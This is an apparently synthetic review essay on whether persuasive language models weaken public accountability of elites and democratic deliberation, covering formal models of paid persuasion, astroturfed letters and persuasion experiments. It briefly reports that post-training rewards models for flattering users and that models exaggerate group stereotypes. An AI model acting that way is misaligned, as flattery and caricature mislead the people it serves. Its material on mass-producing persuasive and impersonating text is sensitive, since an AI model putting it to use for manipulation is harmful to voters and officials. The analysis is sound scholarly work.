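# Whether persuasive language models threaten elite accountability and public deliberation

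## What accountability and deliberation need, and where persuasive text enters

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text until they can write and converse in ordinary language. Since OpenAI put one on a public website, ChatGPT, in November 2022, almost anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a competent page of argument for any side of a question in a few seconds. Writing like that used to take education and time, or the money to hire someone who had both. Democratic politics depends on argument at nearly every stage, so making arguments this easy to produce could make it harder for the public to hold powerful people to account. It could also change how well citizens argue with each other. Researchers disagree about how big the changes will be and whether they will be good or bad.

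### The public's hold on elites

An elite is a person or organisation with unusual power over public decisions or markets. The term is neutral and covers officeholders, parties, large firms, organised interests and the owners of AI systems. A town's mayor is an elite, as is a county's only water company. Elite accountability is the public's ability to learn what elites do, tell them what it wants, and reward or punish them for the result. For example, if a mayor closes the library, residents can read about it in the local paper, write to the council to object, and vote the mayor out at the next election.

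Democracies normally have elites. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in the *Introduction* to their 1999 book on representation, describe modern democracy as a competitive oligarchy, in which a few people rule but everyone else chooses them and can replace them. In their idealised cycle, citizens form preferences from what they value and what they believe about policies. They signal those preferences through polls, demonstrations, letter campaigns and votes. The government then adopts policies, whose outcomes depend partly on luck. At the next election, voters look at the outcomes and either keep the government or vote it out.

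Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability more strictly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Because all of this happens after the fact, Bovens treats telling officials what to do next as consultation. Manin and colleagues also use a separate word, "responsive", for governments that follow such signals. The distinction is fair, but one reason to keep signalling within the wider idea of accountability is that a public that cannot make its wishes known will have trouble showing afterwards that anyone ignored them.

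All three steps depend on text. Citizens rarely watch a decision being made, so they learn about it from budgets, audit reports, press conferences and the news. This is a weak point even without AI, because politicians know and do things that citizens can monitor only with effort or cannot see at all, as Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999) point out in *Elections and Representation*. Citizens say what they want in letters, petitions and comments on proposed rules. Reward and punishment may end in a vote or a fine, but people usually argue first about who was at fault.

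Persuasion is part of the formal definition of accountability. Manin and colleagues say that citizens judge both outcomes and the messages in which officials explain their actions, so a good enough excuse can substitute for a good outcome. Bovens does not count propaganda as giving an account, because a real forum can ask questions. Publicity can also be a punishment. The former European commissioner Edith Cresson faced two courts after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and Bovens also counts the damage that bad publicity did to her image and career as a consequence.

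### Being moved by reasons

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons among citizens, and between citizens and officials, before a collective decision. For example, parents deliberate when they argue about a phone ban at a school board meeting before the board votes.

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation minimally, as people communicating with each other and weighing preferences, values and interests on matters of common concern, so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction. Ideally, no one uses threats or force, participants respect each other, and they change their minds because of good arguments rather than bad ones. Some early formulations of this ideal seemed to require that everyone have equal influence on the result. Critics noticed that this would give bad arguments the same weight as good ones, and proposed an equal opportunity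 to influence the result instead.

Theorists have also broadened what they count as good argument. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who did the most to revive the subject, at first described a public sphere of "rational-critical debate". Others objected that this favours people who speak in an academic style, and most theorists now also accept personal testimony, stories and rhetoric. This makes LLMs harder to judge. A chatbot's story about a flooded town does not break the rules just because it moves people, but it is a different matter if the chatbot presents the story as testimony and nobody lived it.

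Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, put the duty to give reasons first. The people affected should be able to understand those reasons, and the decision should bind for a while but stay open to challenge. Their example is the debate in 2002 and 2003 over invading Iraq. They think poorly of that debate, which the invasion cut short, but it shows how deliberation supports accountability. The US government had put its reasons on record, notably the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so critics could later check them against what turned out to be true.

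Gutmann and Thompson also allow citizens to rely on experts, under two conditions. The experts must explain the basis for their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and citizens need some independent reason to trust them, such as a record of reliable judgements. It seems reasonable to apply the same conditions to an LLM that answers a voter's questions, and fluent writing does not meet either of them.

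People feared that skilful talk would beat good reasons long before computers existed. In *Politics*, Aristotle blamed most revolutions in democracies on demagogues, popular leaders who attacked the rich until the rich banded together and overthrew the democracy, as in Cos, Rhodes and Megara. He wrote that earlier demagogues were often generals too, and could make themselves tyrants. By his own day, rhetoric had advanced and orators led the people, but they rarely seized power because they knew little about war. If he is right, persuasion is most dangerous when the persuader already has another kind of power.

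Hamilton had the same worry in *The Federalist 1* (1787), the first of a series of newspaper essays supporting the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that most of the men who destroyed republics began by flattering the people, "commencing Demagogues and ending Tyrants". He warned readers against any influence except the evidence of truth. Writing as "Publius", he then declared his support for the Constitution and declined to discuss his motives, but promised: "My arguments will be open to all, and may be judged of by all."

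That is still a useful test. A persuader can pass it while using a pen name and having an interest in the result, provided that everybody can see the argument and answer it. An essay in a New York newspaper passes, but a million private chatbot conversations, each worded differently, would have a hard time passing because opponents never see the arguments they need to answer.

### Three routes for cheap persuasion

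Easily produced persuasive text can travel from elites to the public, from the public to officials, and among citizens. People have predicted both harms and benefits from each route.

One place persuasive text enters is in how elites address the public. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024), a review whose 23 authors included staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, describes a widespread concern that LLMs will spread misinformation, or produce political messages so persuasive that voters stop deciding in their own interest. It also raises the subtler possibility that, if many people get their political information from a few assistants, even a weak slant could shift opinion across a whole population. But the same assistants could give voters accurate, balanced information about policies and leaders, and could automate fact-checking. Even tailored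 campaign messages, despite their bad reputation, might draw in voters whose concerns campaigns usually ignore.

The main worry about text sent from the public to officials is impersonation. Political scientists warned in 2023 that a single operator could send legislators and agencies thousands of different, plausible letters from constituents who do not exist. Officials would then misread what the public wants, or stop trusting their mail. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe how LLM summaries might let governments respond to more of what people write in public consultations. An inclusive consultation produces a vast amount of text, and civil servants who work through it by hand lose information and introduce their own biases. Summerfield and colleagues add that LLMs could give citizens accurate information about their rights, which would help anyone who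 wants to complain.

The predicted harm among citizens is that models will flatter them. Summerfield and colleagues consider whether personalised models will feed users their own preconceptions and shield them from opposing views, though they note that researchers now doubt the older claim that social media creates "echo chambers". They also worry that models will caricature social and political groups. American partisans already have exaggerated ideas about each other. Republicans think 32% of Democrats identify as LGBTQ, when the real figure is 6%, and Democrats think 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year, when the real figure is 2%. Without careful prompting, LLMs tend to exaggerate group stereotypes in a similar way. The corresponding hope is that models will show people a range of legitimate opinions, and perhaps mediate group discussions.

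Lazar and Manuali are only partly convinced by such hopes. They argue that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent procedures for settling conflicts, and that LLMs should not replace those procedures. They would keep LLMs well away from formal decisions, but they expect LLMs to help in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold their leaders to account.

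In practice, the routes can combine. A firm might use a chatbot to persuade real customers, who then write to a regulator. No one has forged anything, but the regulator receives the firm's argument as if it came from the public.

### How a model comes to write persuasively

A developer does not have to aim for persuasion to get it. In the first stage of training, as Lazar and Manuali outline, the developer converts a vast quantity of text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and trains the model to predict the next one. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty:

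penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the token that really came next)

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "My opponent voted to raise your taxes". If the model gave "taxes" a probability of 0.1 after the preceding words, the penalty is 2.3 (using natural logarithms). If it gave 0.6, the penalty is 0.5. Training lowers this penalty over enormous numbers of sentences, including those in speeches, opinion columns and sales copy, and the model gets good at continuing an argument the way a practised writer would.

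The resulting model completes text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how it responds. Developers show the model examples of good answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores often come from human ratings, and Summerfield and colleagues report that raters tend to reward replies that echo the user's sentiments. Developers also use this stage to make models give balanced answers or refuse to take sides. They could just as well score replies by how far they move a reader's opinion, so how persuasive a model is depends partly on what its owner chose to reward.

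### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence about persuasion comes from randomised experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two typical ones from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. A survey program randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four of them, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, argued against the person's existing view, using a different strategy in each group. The other two were control groups.

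Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before anyone reads the message. If 1,000 people take part, 400 of them Republicans, and a coin flip decides who gets the message, each group will have about 200 Republicans. Any sizeable difference between the groups afterward probably comes from the message.

The comparison group shows how opinions would have changed without the message. Suppose average agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 50 to 54 among people who read an LLM-written message and from 50 to 51 among people who read something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups afterwards, 54 − 51 = 3 points, not the full 4-point rise. If the comparison group had read a human-written message and ended at 53, the 1-point difference would instead measure the LLM's advantage over a human writer.

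A confidence interval shows how much chance could have blurred the estimate. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect. For two groups of equal size it is roughly:

effect ± 1.96 × (standard deviation) × √(2 / people per group)

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If it is 25 points and each group has 1,000 people, an effect of 3 points has an interval from 0.8 to 5.2, so the message very likely had some effect. With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from −3.9 to 9.9, and the same 3 points could easily be noise.

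The standardised effect size is the effect divided by the standard deviation. It lets readers compare studies that used different scales. In the example it is 3 / 25 = 0.12, which is small.

Argyle and colleagues found effects of about 0.05 to 0.08 on a measure where a person could move by at most 2 units, which they convert to 2.5 to 4 percentage points. One strategy, a gentle interview meant to help people persuade themselves, had no clear effect on immigration views. They also found no clear difference between a generic message and one tailored to the reader. Their design could reliably detect gaps of about 2 points, so a large advantage for tailoring is unlikely in that setting, but a very small one could have gone undetected.

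An average shift of three points could mean that everybody moved by 3, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest stayed put. A 3-point move on an agreement scale is also not the same as 3% of the vote. The participants received $3 for their time, and Argyle and colleagues accept that the effects might shrink among the distractions of ordinary life. They also don't know what repeated exposure would do. Summerfield and colleagues averaged results across the early trials but warned against making too much of the result, because the studies used different models, formats and comparison groups.

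The size of a persuasive effect also doesn't measure the quality of the argument. An experiment could find that an accurate statistic and an invented one each move readers by 3 points. Judging whether the readers deliberated well requires checking the claims separately.

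## Formal models: what cheaper persuasion and cheaper writing would do

An experiment can measure how much one message persuades its readers, but it can't show what a government or a company would do if persuasion became cheap. Economists study that question with formal models. They specify what each party wants, what it knows and what each action costs, and then calculate each party's best choice. The numbers below are made up to show how the models work.

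### The price of a majority

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies. One issue has two possible policies, 0 and 1, and a share p of the public supports policy 1. Policy 1 passes if p is above one half, and policy 0 passes if p is below it. At exactly one half, the elite chooses. The elite gains H if its preferred policy passes and nothing otherwise.

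Before the decision, the elite can pay c(x) to shift p by an amount x. The cost is convex, so each extra point of support costs more than the one before. That seems reasonable, since a campaign wins over waverers first and has to work harder on everyone else.

The elite won't pay more than H, so the largest shift worth buying, Δ, satisfies c(Δ) = H. Suppose c(x) = kx², where a lower k means cheaper persuasion. Then kΔ² = H, so Δ = √(H/k). With H = 1, the elite will pay to move at most 20% of the public when k = 25 and 50% when k = 4.

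Suppose the elite starts with 25% support and needs another 25 points. When k = 25, those points would cost 25 × 0.25² = 1.56, which is more than the policy is worth, so the elite gives up and the majority gets its way. When k = 4, the same points cost 0.25, and the elite buys its majority with 0.75 to spare. Because the cost rises with the square of the points gained, persuasion has to get about six times cheaper for the elite's reach to grow two and a half times.

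Nobody breaks a rule in the second case, because the majority still decides. But in the idealised cycle that Manin and colleagues described, citizens form their own preferences and then signal them to the government, whereas here the government has paid to shape those preferences. Kunievsky leaves open whether the elite means well. The model would fit a health ministry promoting a useful vaccine as well as a minister enriching friends, and in both cases the public finds it harder to refuse.

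### Why an elite might want a divided public

Adding a second decision to the model produces a stranger result. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next time, and public opinion stays where the elite left it. A large majority for policy 1 therefore helps the elite now but becomes an obstacle if circumstances change and it wants a different policy.

For example, let k = 4 and suppose 70% of the public supports policy 1, which the elite wants today. The elite is equally likely to want policy 0 or policy 1 next time. If it does nothing now, it may have to shift opinion by 20 points later at a cost of 0.16, so its expected cost is 0.08. If it instead reduces support for policy 1 to about 63% now, at a cost of 0.02, its expected later cost falls to about 0.04. Shrinking its own majority in advance lowers the elite's total expected cost because two small shifts cost less than one large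 one.

Kunievsky proves that a lone elite in this model never gains by moving opinion further from an even split, and that once opinion reaches an even split, the elite keeps it there. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". It is stronger when the elite is patient or the stakes are high, and weaker when the elite expects its preferences to stay the same.

Kunievsky also concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift towards an even split. However, the proof assumes that the value the elite places on each future level of support stays fixed as persuasion gets cheaper. But that value changes, because cheaper persuasion also makes it cheaper to change course later, so the elite has less need to prepare. In the example, the two effects cancel out, and the elite moves support from 70% to 63% whether k is 25 or 4. It seems safer to claim that cheaper persuasion leads elites to intervene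 even when opinion is more lopsided. From 90% support, the elite does nothing when k = 25 but moves support to about 77% when k = 4. In Kunievsky's computer solutions for longer horizons, elites also intervene from a much wider range of starting points as costs fall.

"Polarization" here means only how evenly people split on an issue. A town that splits evenly over a parking rule is as polarized as it can be, even if everyone stays friends. Hostility between parties could grow a lot without changing p.

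### When a rival will take over

When two elites take turns in power and always want opposite things, an even split in public opinion becomes risky for the one in power, because the next government can tip it the other way.

Suppose k = 25 for both elites. Elite A is in power, wants policy 1 and has 60% support for it. There is an 80% chance that A will still favour policy 1 when elite B takes over. If A leaves support at 60%, B can move it across the 50% line at a cost of 0.25, so B will get whatever it wants. If A instead spends 0.25 to raise support to 70%, B would have to spend 1 to gain 1, so it leaves opinion alone. A's total payoff is then 1 − 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.55, compared with 1 for doing nothing. An elite with no rival would have let support fall to about 58%.

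Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. They are only half locked because A also fails to get the policy it wants if circumstances change and it comes to prefer policy 0.

As persuasion gets cheaper, these safe positions move closer to unanimity. When k = 4, only unanimous support would stop B, and in this example A would still find unanimity worth buying. When k is below 4, even unanimity isn't safe, because B can win over half the population for less than the policy is worth. In the long-running version, which Kunievsky solved numerically, opinion also ends up near an even split when the rivals' costs are low. Falling costs could therefore increase agreement at first and then reduce it.

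Kunievsky gives both elites the same costs, and this assumption probably matters most for accountability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that contests of persuasion will come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI systems. Suppose A has such a system (k = 4), B doesn't (k = 25), and A starts with only 25% support. A can raise its support to 70% at a cost of 0.81, which wins today's decision and makes a reversal too costly for B. If B had the same system, A would do better to raise its support only to a bare majority, which B would overturn at the next turn. In this model, cheap persuasion is much worse when only one elite has it than when both do.

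### Persuasion that fails, and people who answer back

The model assumes that the elite gets exactly as much persuasion as it pays for. In practice, AI may not have lowered k as much as the price of text suggests. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment with 5,267 people that compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model, but a newer chatbot would still lower k only if it could reach people, hold their attention and change their minds for less than an advertisement can. The change would also have to last until the decision.

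In the model, only the elite in power can persuade anyone during its turn. If both sides campaign at once and their messages cancel out, as is often claimed about elections, p might hardly move however cheap the messages are.

People may also see through attempts to persuade them. *Creating Confusion* models a politician who can distort information at a cost and an audience that knows about the distortion and allows for it. The audience's beliefs are right on average but less precise, and the politician benefits only if the cost of manipulation falls far enough. This harm differs from that of a bought majority because voters may be unable to tell a good mayor from a bad one even when nobody has fooled them.

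Kunievsky's model has no press. *Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024) shows why adding a good one might not help. A troll farm is a group of coordinated accounts whose messages imitate real people or reliable news. In this model, each voter receives one message and can't tell whether it is genuine. The troll farm works for the government, but it sends the government's supporters fake bad news so that they stop believing the real bad news.

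Suppose a supporter thinks there is a 50% chance that the government is competent and would stop supporting it if that fell below 40%. A genuine bad report is four times as likely if the government is incompetent, so it would normally lower the figure to 20%. But if half of all the messages reaching such voters are fakes, and all the fakes are bad news, a supporter who knows this and reasons perfectly will lower the figure only to 40% after a bad report, and so will keep supporting the government.

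Better journalism can make this worse, because fakes gain credibility from the reports they imitate. Denter and Ginzburg find that better journalism helps again if voters receive few enough fakes, for instance because many can recognise them. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) similarly finds that a persuader may send vaguer messages when the audience is more willing to check them, though under other assumptions messages become more precise when outside information is easier to get.

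*Troll Farms* also conflicts with Kunievsky on polarisation. Denter and Ginzburg find that a more polarised electorate can be harder to manipulate, because firm opponents need much stronger evidence to change sides. An elite that divided the public by making people angry could therefore make them more expensive to persuade. In Kunievsky's model, the cost of persuasion depends only on how many people's views have to change, not on how firmly they hold them.

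Elites are not the only ones who could pay for persuasion. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that AI chatbots reduced polarisation in two online trials with representative American samples. This doesn't refute Kunievsky, whose model is about what an elite would choose to buy, but a charity or a public broadcaster could pay for persuasion that reduces polarisation.

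Elites in the model also face no punishment for manipulating people, but one is easy to add. The elite with 25% support and k = 4 pays 0.25 for a policy worth 1, so only an expected penalty above 0.75 would deter it. A one-in-four chance of losing something worth three times the policy would leave it indifferent. The penalty needed to deter it grows as persuasion gets cheaper. Voters who resent a campaign about taxes can also punish the government over schools, but the model leaves out this possible check because it has only one issue.

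To test the model, researchers would need to know what it costs to shift a whole population's opinion by one lasting percentage point, whether the tenth point costs more than the first, and whether competing parties pay similar prices. The model's most distinctive prediction is that an elite with no rivals will spend money to reduce its own majorities. If unchallenged governments keep trying to push their support as high as it will go, the one-elite model is wrong about them. One-party states have often advertised near-unanimous support, which seems to count against the model, although their leaders may have been worried about rivals inside the party. Where parties alternate in power, evidence for the model would be spending that continues past 50% support and stops at about the point where the other side could no longer afford to reverse the result.

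### Why a letter has to cost something

Cheaper persuasion helps the persuader in Kunievsky's model, at least until a rival has it too. Letters to officials are different because part of their value comes from the effort of writing them. This makes them a costly signal, meaning a message that is informative because sending it took effort or money.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, use the example of a planned paper mill to explain this. A local environmental group knows whether the mill's pollution will be severe or slight. The official who sets the rules doesn't know, and wants strict rules only if the pollution will be severe. The group leans towards strict rules in both cases, so the official can't simply take its word.

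Suppose strict rules are worth 3 to the group if the pollution is severe and 1 if it is slight. If a campaign costs 2, the group will campaign only when the pollution is severe, so the official can infer the severity from whether it campaigns. If a campaign costs 0.5, the group will campaign either way and the official learns nothing. If it costs 4, the group will not campaign even when the pollution is severe. In general, a campaign is informative when its cost lies between a(2δ − a) and a(2δ + a), where a is the gap between the two levels of harm and δ is the group's bias. Both a and δ are 1 in the example.

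So the effect of a drop in cost depends on where the cost started. A drop from 4 to 2 gives the group a voice, but a further drop to 0.5 makes that voice worthless. For someone who struggles with official English, writing to a regulator may well have taken too much effort before LLMs. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without an LLM, and the LLM made the writing significantly easier.

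An official responding to a crowd also has to consider who is in it. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993), extremists protest whatever the facts are, so a sensible leader subtracts them from the turnout and responds to the number of moderates. That works as long as the leader can estimate how many extremists there are, but a few extremists could use an LLM to pass for many moderates.

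### A flood of letters under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an official should assign to broad opposition after receiving a flood of letters:

probability of broad opposition = (prior × chance of a flood if opposition is broad) / (overall chance of a flood)

Suppose the prior probability of broad opposition, before any letters arrive, is 0.2. When letters take effort, the chance of a flood of letters is 0.8 if opposition is broad and 0.05 if it isn't. A flood therefore raises the probability of broad opposition to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8.

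When writing takes less effort, more of the real opponents manage to write, so the first chance rises to 0.9. But a handful of people can now produce a flood of letters on their own, so the second rises to 0.7. The result becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or about 0.24. The letters have raised the official's estimate only from 20% to 24%, which gives the official little reason to read them.

Out of 1,000 proposals, 200 face broad opposition. When letters take effort to write, officials get floods of letters on 200 proposals, and 160 of those floods reflect broad opposition. When letters take almost no effort, officials get 740 floods, of which 180 reflect broad opposition. Officials can still learn from the absence of a flood, which lowers the probability of broad opposition from 20% to about 8% even when letters take almost no effort.

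An official who fails to adjust will keep treating each flood as 80% likely to be real and give in to small groups most of the time. Officials could easily fail to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI.

An official who does adjust will ignore honest writers along with fake ones. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. AI cuts the cost of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. But readers know that the professor is now tempted to write strong letters for ordinary students, so the chance that they take a strong letter seriously drops from 2/3 to 1/6. The professor's expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. Promising not to use the AI wouldn't help, because nobody could check.

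### Forgery before LLMs, and checks on it

Astroturfing, an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, long predates LLMs. Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of a public relations firm whose staff phoned people, offered to write their letters for them, and copied the letters out by hand, using "little kitty cat stationery" if the sender was an old lady. The firm paid for handwriting and varied stamps because officials took them as evidence of effort. An LLM can vary the wording for almost nothing, but it doesn't remove the physical work of mailing letters.

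Lyon and Maxwell also calculate how much auditing would deter a firm from secretly paying a friendly group to lobby. The official has to audit at least a fraction 1 − S/G of the groups that lobby, where S is the payment the group would demand and G is what the firm gains from lenient rules. That is half of the groups if S is half of G, but nine in ten if cheaper lobbying brings S down to a tenth of G. They conclude that making firms disclose such payments would help officials, but that firms could still keep officials uninformed in other ways, such as openly paying their critics.

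Officials could also look for signals that still take effort to produce. The political scientist Douglas Kriner, in The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, expects legislators to discount the volume of text they receive and rely more on polls and town halls. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a similar shift among employers, who turned to work histories after an AI tool cut the link between tailored cover letters and callbacks by 52%. Identity checks would restore some of the effort of writing to an agency, including for honest people. One person interviewed by Planning Magazine fears that such guardrails will discourage people from taking part at all.

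### Measuring whether the signal has weakened

Researchers could estimate the two probabilities in the Bayes example by taking a large set of proposals, using polls to identify which faced broad opposition, and counting how often proposals with and without it drew a flood of letters before and after LLMs spread. In the example, a flood was 16 times as likely with broad opposition as without it before LLMs spread, and only about 1.3 times as likely afterwards. If the real ratio has barely changed, the signal model is wrong about letters to officials, at least so far.

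The closest thing to a test comes from petitions. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) compared how Change.org petitions changed in the United States, Great Britain and Canada, where users got an AI writing tool, with how they changed in Australia, where users got it ten weeks later. With the tool, petitions got longer, used more varied vocabulary and became more alike. Raters also found them better written and more persuasive. Yet the share that reached ten signatures, which only about 28% of petitions do, fell by 4.65 percentage points. Good writing had predicted success before the tool arrived, but afterwards it predicted success weakly or even predicted failure.

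That is roughly what should happen when good writing no longer takes much effort, although readers may also have been bored by petitions that all sounded the same. Easier writing did not bring the expected flood of participation, which stayed flat. Petition signers also differ from officials in having no duty to work out what the public thinks.

AI-written comments don't appear to be flooding every regulator. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that a detection program classed 131 of 144 comments to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, as fully human. Most of those comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which could always pay for writing. The signal model is about mass campaigns, where one writer might pass for thousands, so a fair test would have to look at those.

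## Experiments with written messages: how LLM text compares with human text

Kunievsky's model of an elite that pays to win majority support assumes that cheap persuasion works. Researchers began testing this assumption almost as soon as LLMs could write a usable paragraph. In the usual experiment, each person reads one short text, written by an LLM or a human, and then gives an opinion.

In an early experiment, published in 2024, the political scientists Palmer and Spirling collected arguments for and against various positions in US politics from online crowd workers and from an LLM. Other crowd workers then judged whether the human or LLM arguments were stronger. The LLM did at least as well as the humans when the judges didn't know who had written each argument, but the judges preferred the human arguments when they did know.

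Palmer and Spirling present these only as "possibility" results. People can pick the stronger of two arguments without changing their minds, so comparing arguments this way measures how good they look. To measure persuasion, researchers have to ask people about the policy itself and include a comparison group.

### Against ordinary writers

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in three experiments with 4,829 Americans. They ran the experiments in November and December 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. In the first, they gave GPT-3 and 50 people the same instructions for writing a message in support of a ban on smoking in public places, and collected 50 messages from the model and one from each person. The human writers could also win $100 for the most persuasive message.

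On a 0 to 100 scale of support, the LLM messages moved readers 3.6 points more than an unrelated text did, and the human messages moved them 3.4 points more. In the second experiment, on an assault weapons ban, which Americans disagree about much more, the effects were 1.8 points for the LLM messages and 2.4 for the human ones. The difference between LLM and human messages was not statistically significant in either experiment. The third experiment had no human-written messages. It covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, and found an effect of about 3 points.

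Another group read LLM messages that a person had picked as the best of five. Across the first two experiments, the picked messages beat the unpicked ones by 0.9 points, a difference just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence that picking helps, but a campaign could generate hundreds of messages and test them on real readers, which might work better than one person's guess.

The LLM messages worked better on people who already agreed. Each extra 10 points of prior support added about half a point to the effect. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that effects this small wouldn't "destabilize society", but that text that strengthens existing beliefs could increase polarisation. He means people moving further apart, not the even split in Kunievsky's model.

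### Against political consultants

Campaigns hire professionals, so a model that only matches crowd workers may not impress them. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 18 messages from eight US political consultants, three for each side of three heated issues. They gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions as the consultants. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, read either three messages or none and then gave their opinions.

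GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the positions and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. The breakdown is more informative than the averages:

| Position the message argued for | GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in points |
|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response to pandemics | 6.3 |
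| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 |

Only the first three leads were statistically significant, and the one on deportations is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. All three are for right-wing positions, and all eight consultants were Democrats. The obvious explanation is that the consultants were worse at writing arguments they didn't believe. Hackenburg and colleagues found that they hadn't written less for the other side, but they may still have put less effort into those messages.

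GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive on the positions the consultants probably agreed with. Even this result may overstate GPT-4's ability relative to consultants, who often work in teams for weeks and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. With only three human messages per position, one weak message could have changed the result a lot. The result suggests that a 2023 model could match a professional at a quick writing task, but not that it could beat a campaign's best work.

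### Size and training

If bigger models are much more persuasive, these results will have gone out of date quickly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested this with 24 models, 720 messages on 10 US issues and 25,982 people. They measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. An average-sized model in their sample moved readers 5.8 points, and the effect grew with the logarithm of size:

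change in effect = 1.26 × ln(new size / old size)

Doubling a model's size adds 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters gives the same improvement as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second increase costs far more.

Even this may overstate how much model size matters. The researchers scored each model on whether its messages were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned position. After they controlled for that score, size no longer clearly mattered. The smallest models were unpersuasive largely because they failed at the task, and the leading models already had perfect scores. One model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the two leading commercial models tested. None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than those by human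 researchers.

People can run a model that small on their own hardware, so a political group can produce persuasive text even if large AI companies refuse to write propaganda for it.

Nobody had trained those 24 models specifically to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model at different stages of training by giving 835 American readers personalised texts on 10 issues. The model was more persuasive after training on persuasive arguments than before (a standardised difference of 0.30). A further stage of training produced no detectable gain.

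In the same experiment, GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than neutral texts did, which conflicts with the earlier experiments. This result looks unreliable, because GPT-4's texts did move readers more than neutral texts in a follow-up analysis that adjusted for readers' starting views, though Dalmiere and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the data. The gain from persuasion training is easier to believe because it comes from comparing the same model before and after training.

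### Tailoring the message to the reader

Many people worry that LLMs will use personal data to write a different message for each voter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a system that did this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their 8,587 participants reported facts such as their age, religion, job and party. For some, GPT-4 then wrote a message on the spot using one to nine of those facts. Others got a generic message, a message tailored to the wrong facts, or no message.

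Averaged over four issues, the tailored messages moved people 4.8 points and the generic ones 6.2, a gap that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the generic messages were clearly better, moving people 11.9 points compared with 7.3 for the tailored ones. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added only 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant.

Messages tailored to the wrong facts moved people only 3.1 points, about half as much as generic ones. A campaign with an out-of-date voter file might therefore do better not to tailor its messages.

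Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may work on most people, or that GPT-4 had a crude idea of what different groups believe. The experiment with consultants offers some support for the second explanation. In that experiment, GPT-4 also wrote as a partisan Democrat or Republican, and matching the reader's party made no clear difference on average. Readers correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailoring.

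*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) did find that political advertisements matched to a reader's personality worked better than unmatched ones. Personality may be a better guide to what persuades someone than age or religion. When critics warned against treating the GPT-4 result as final, the researchers agreed, writing in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they expect future experiments to find some advantage for personalised messages.

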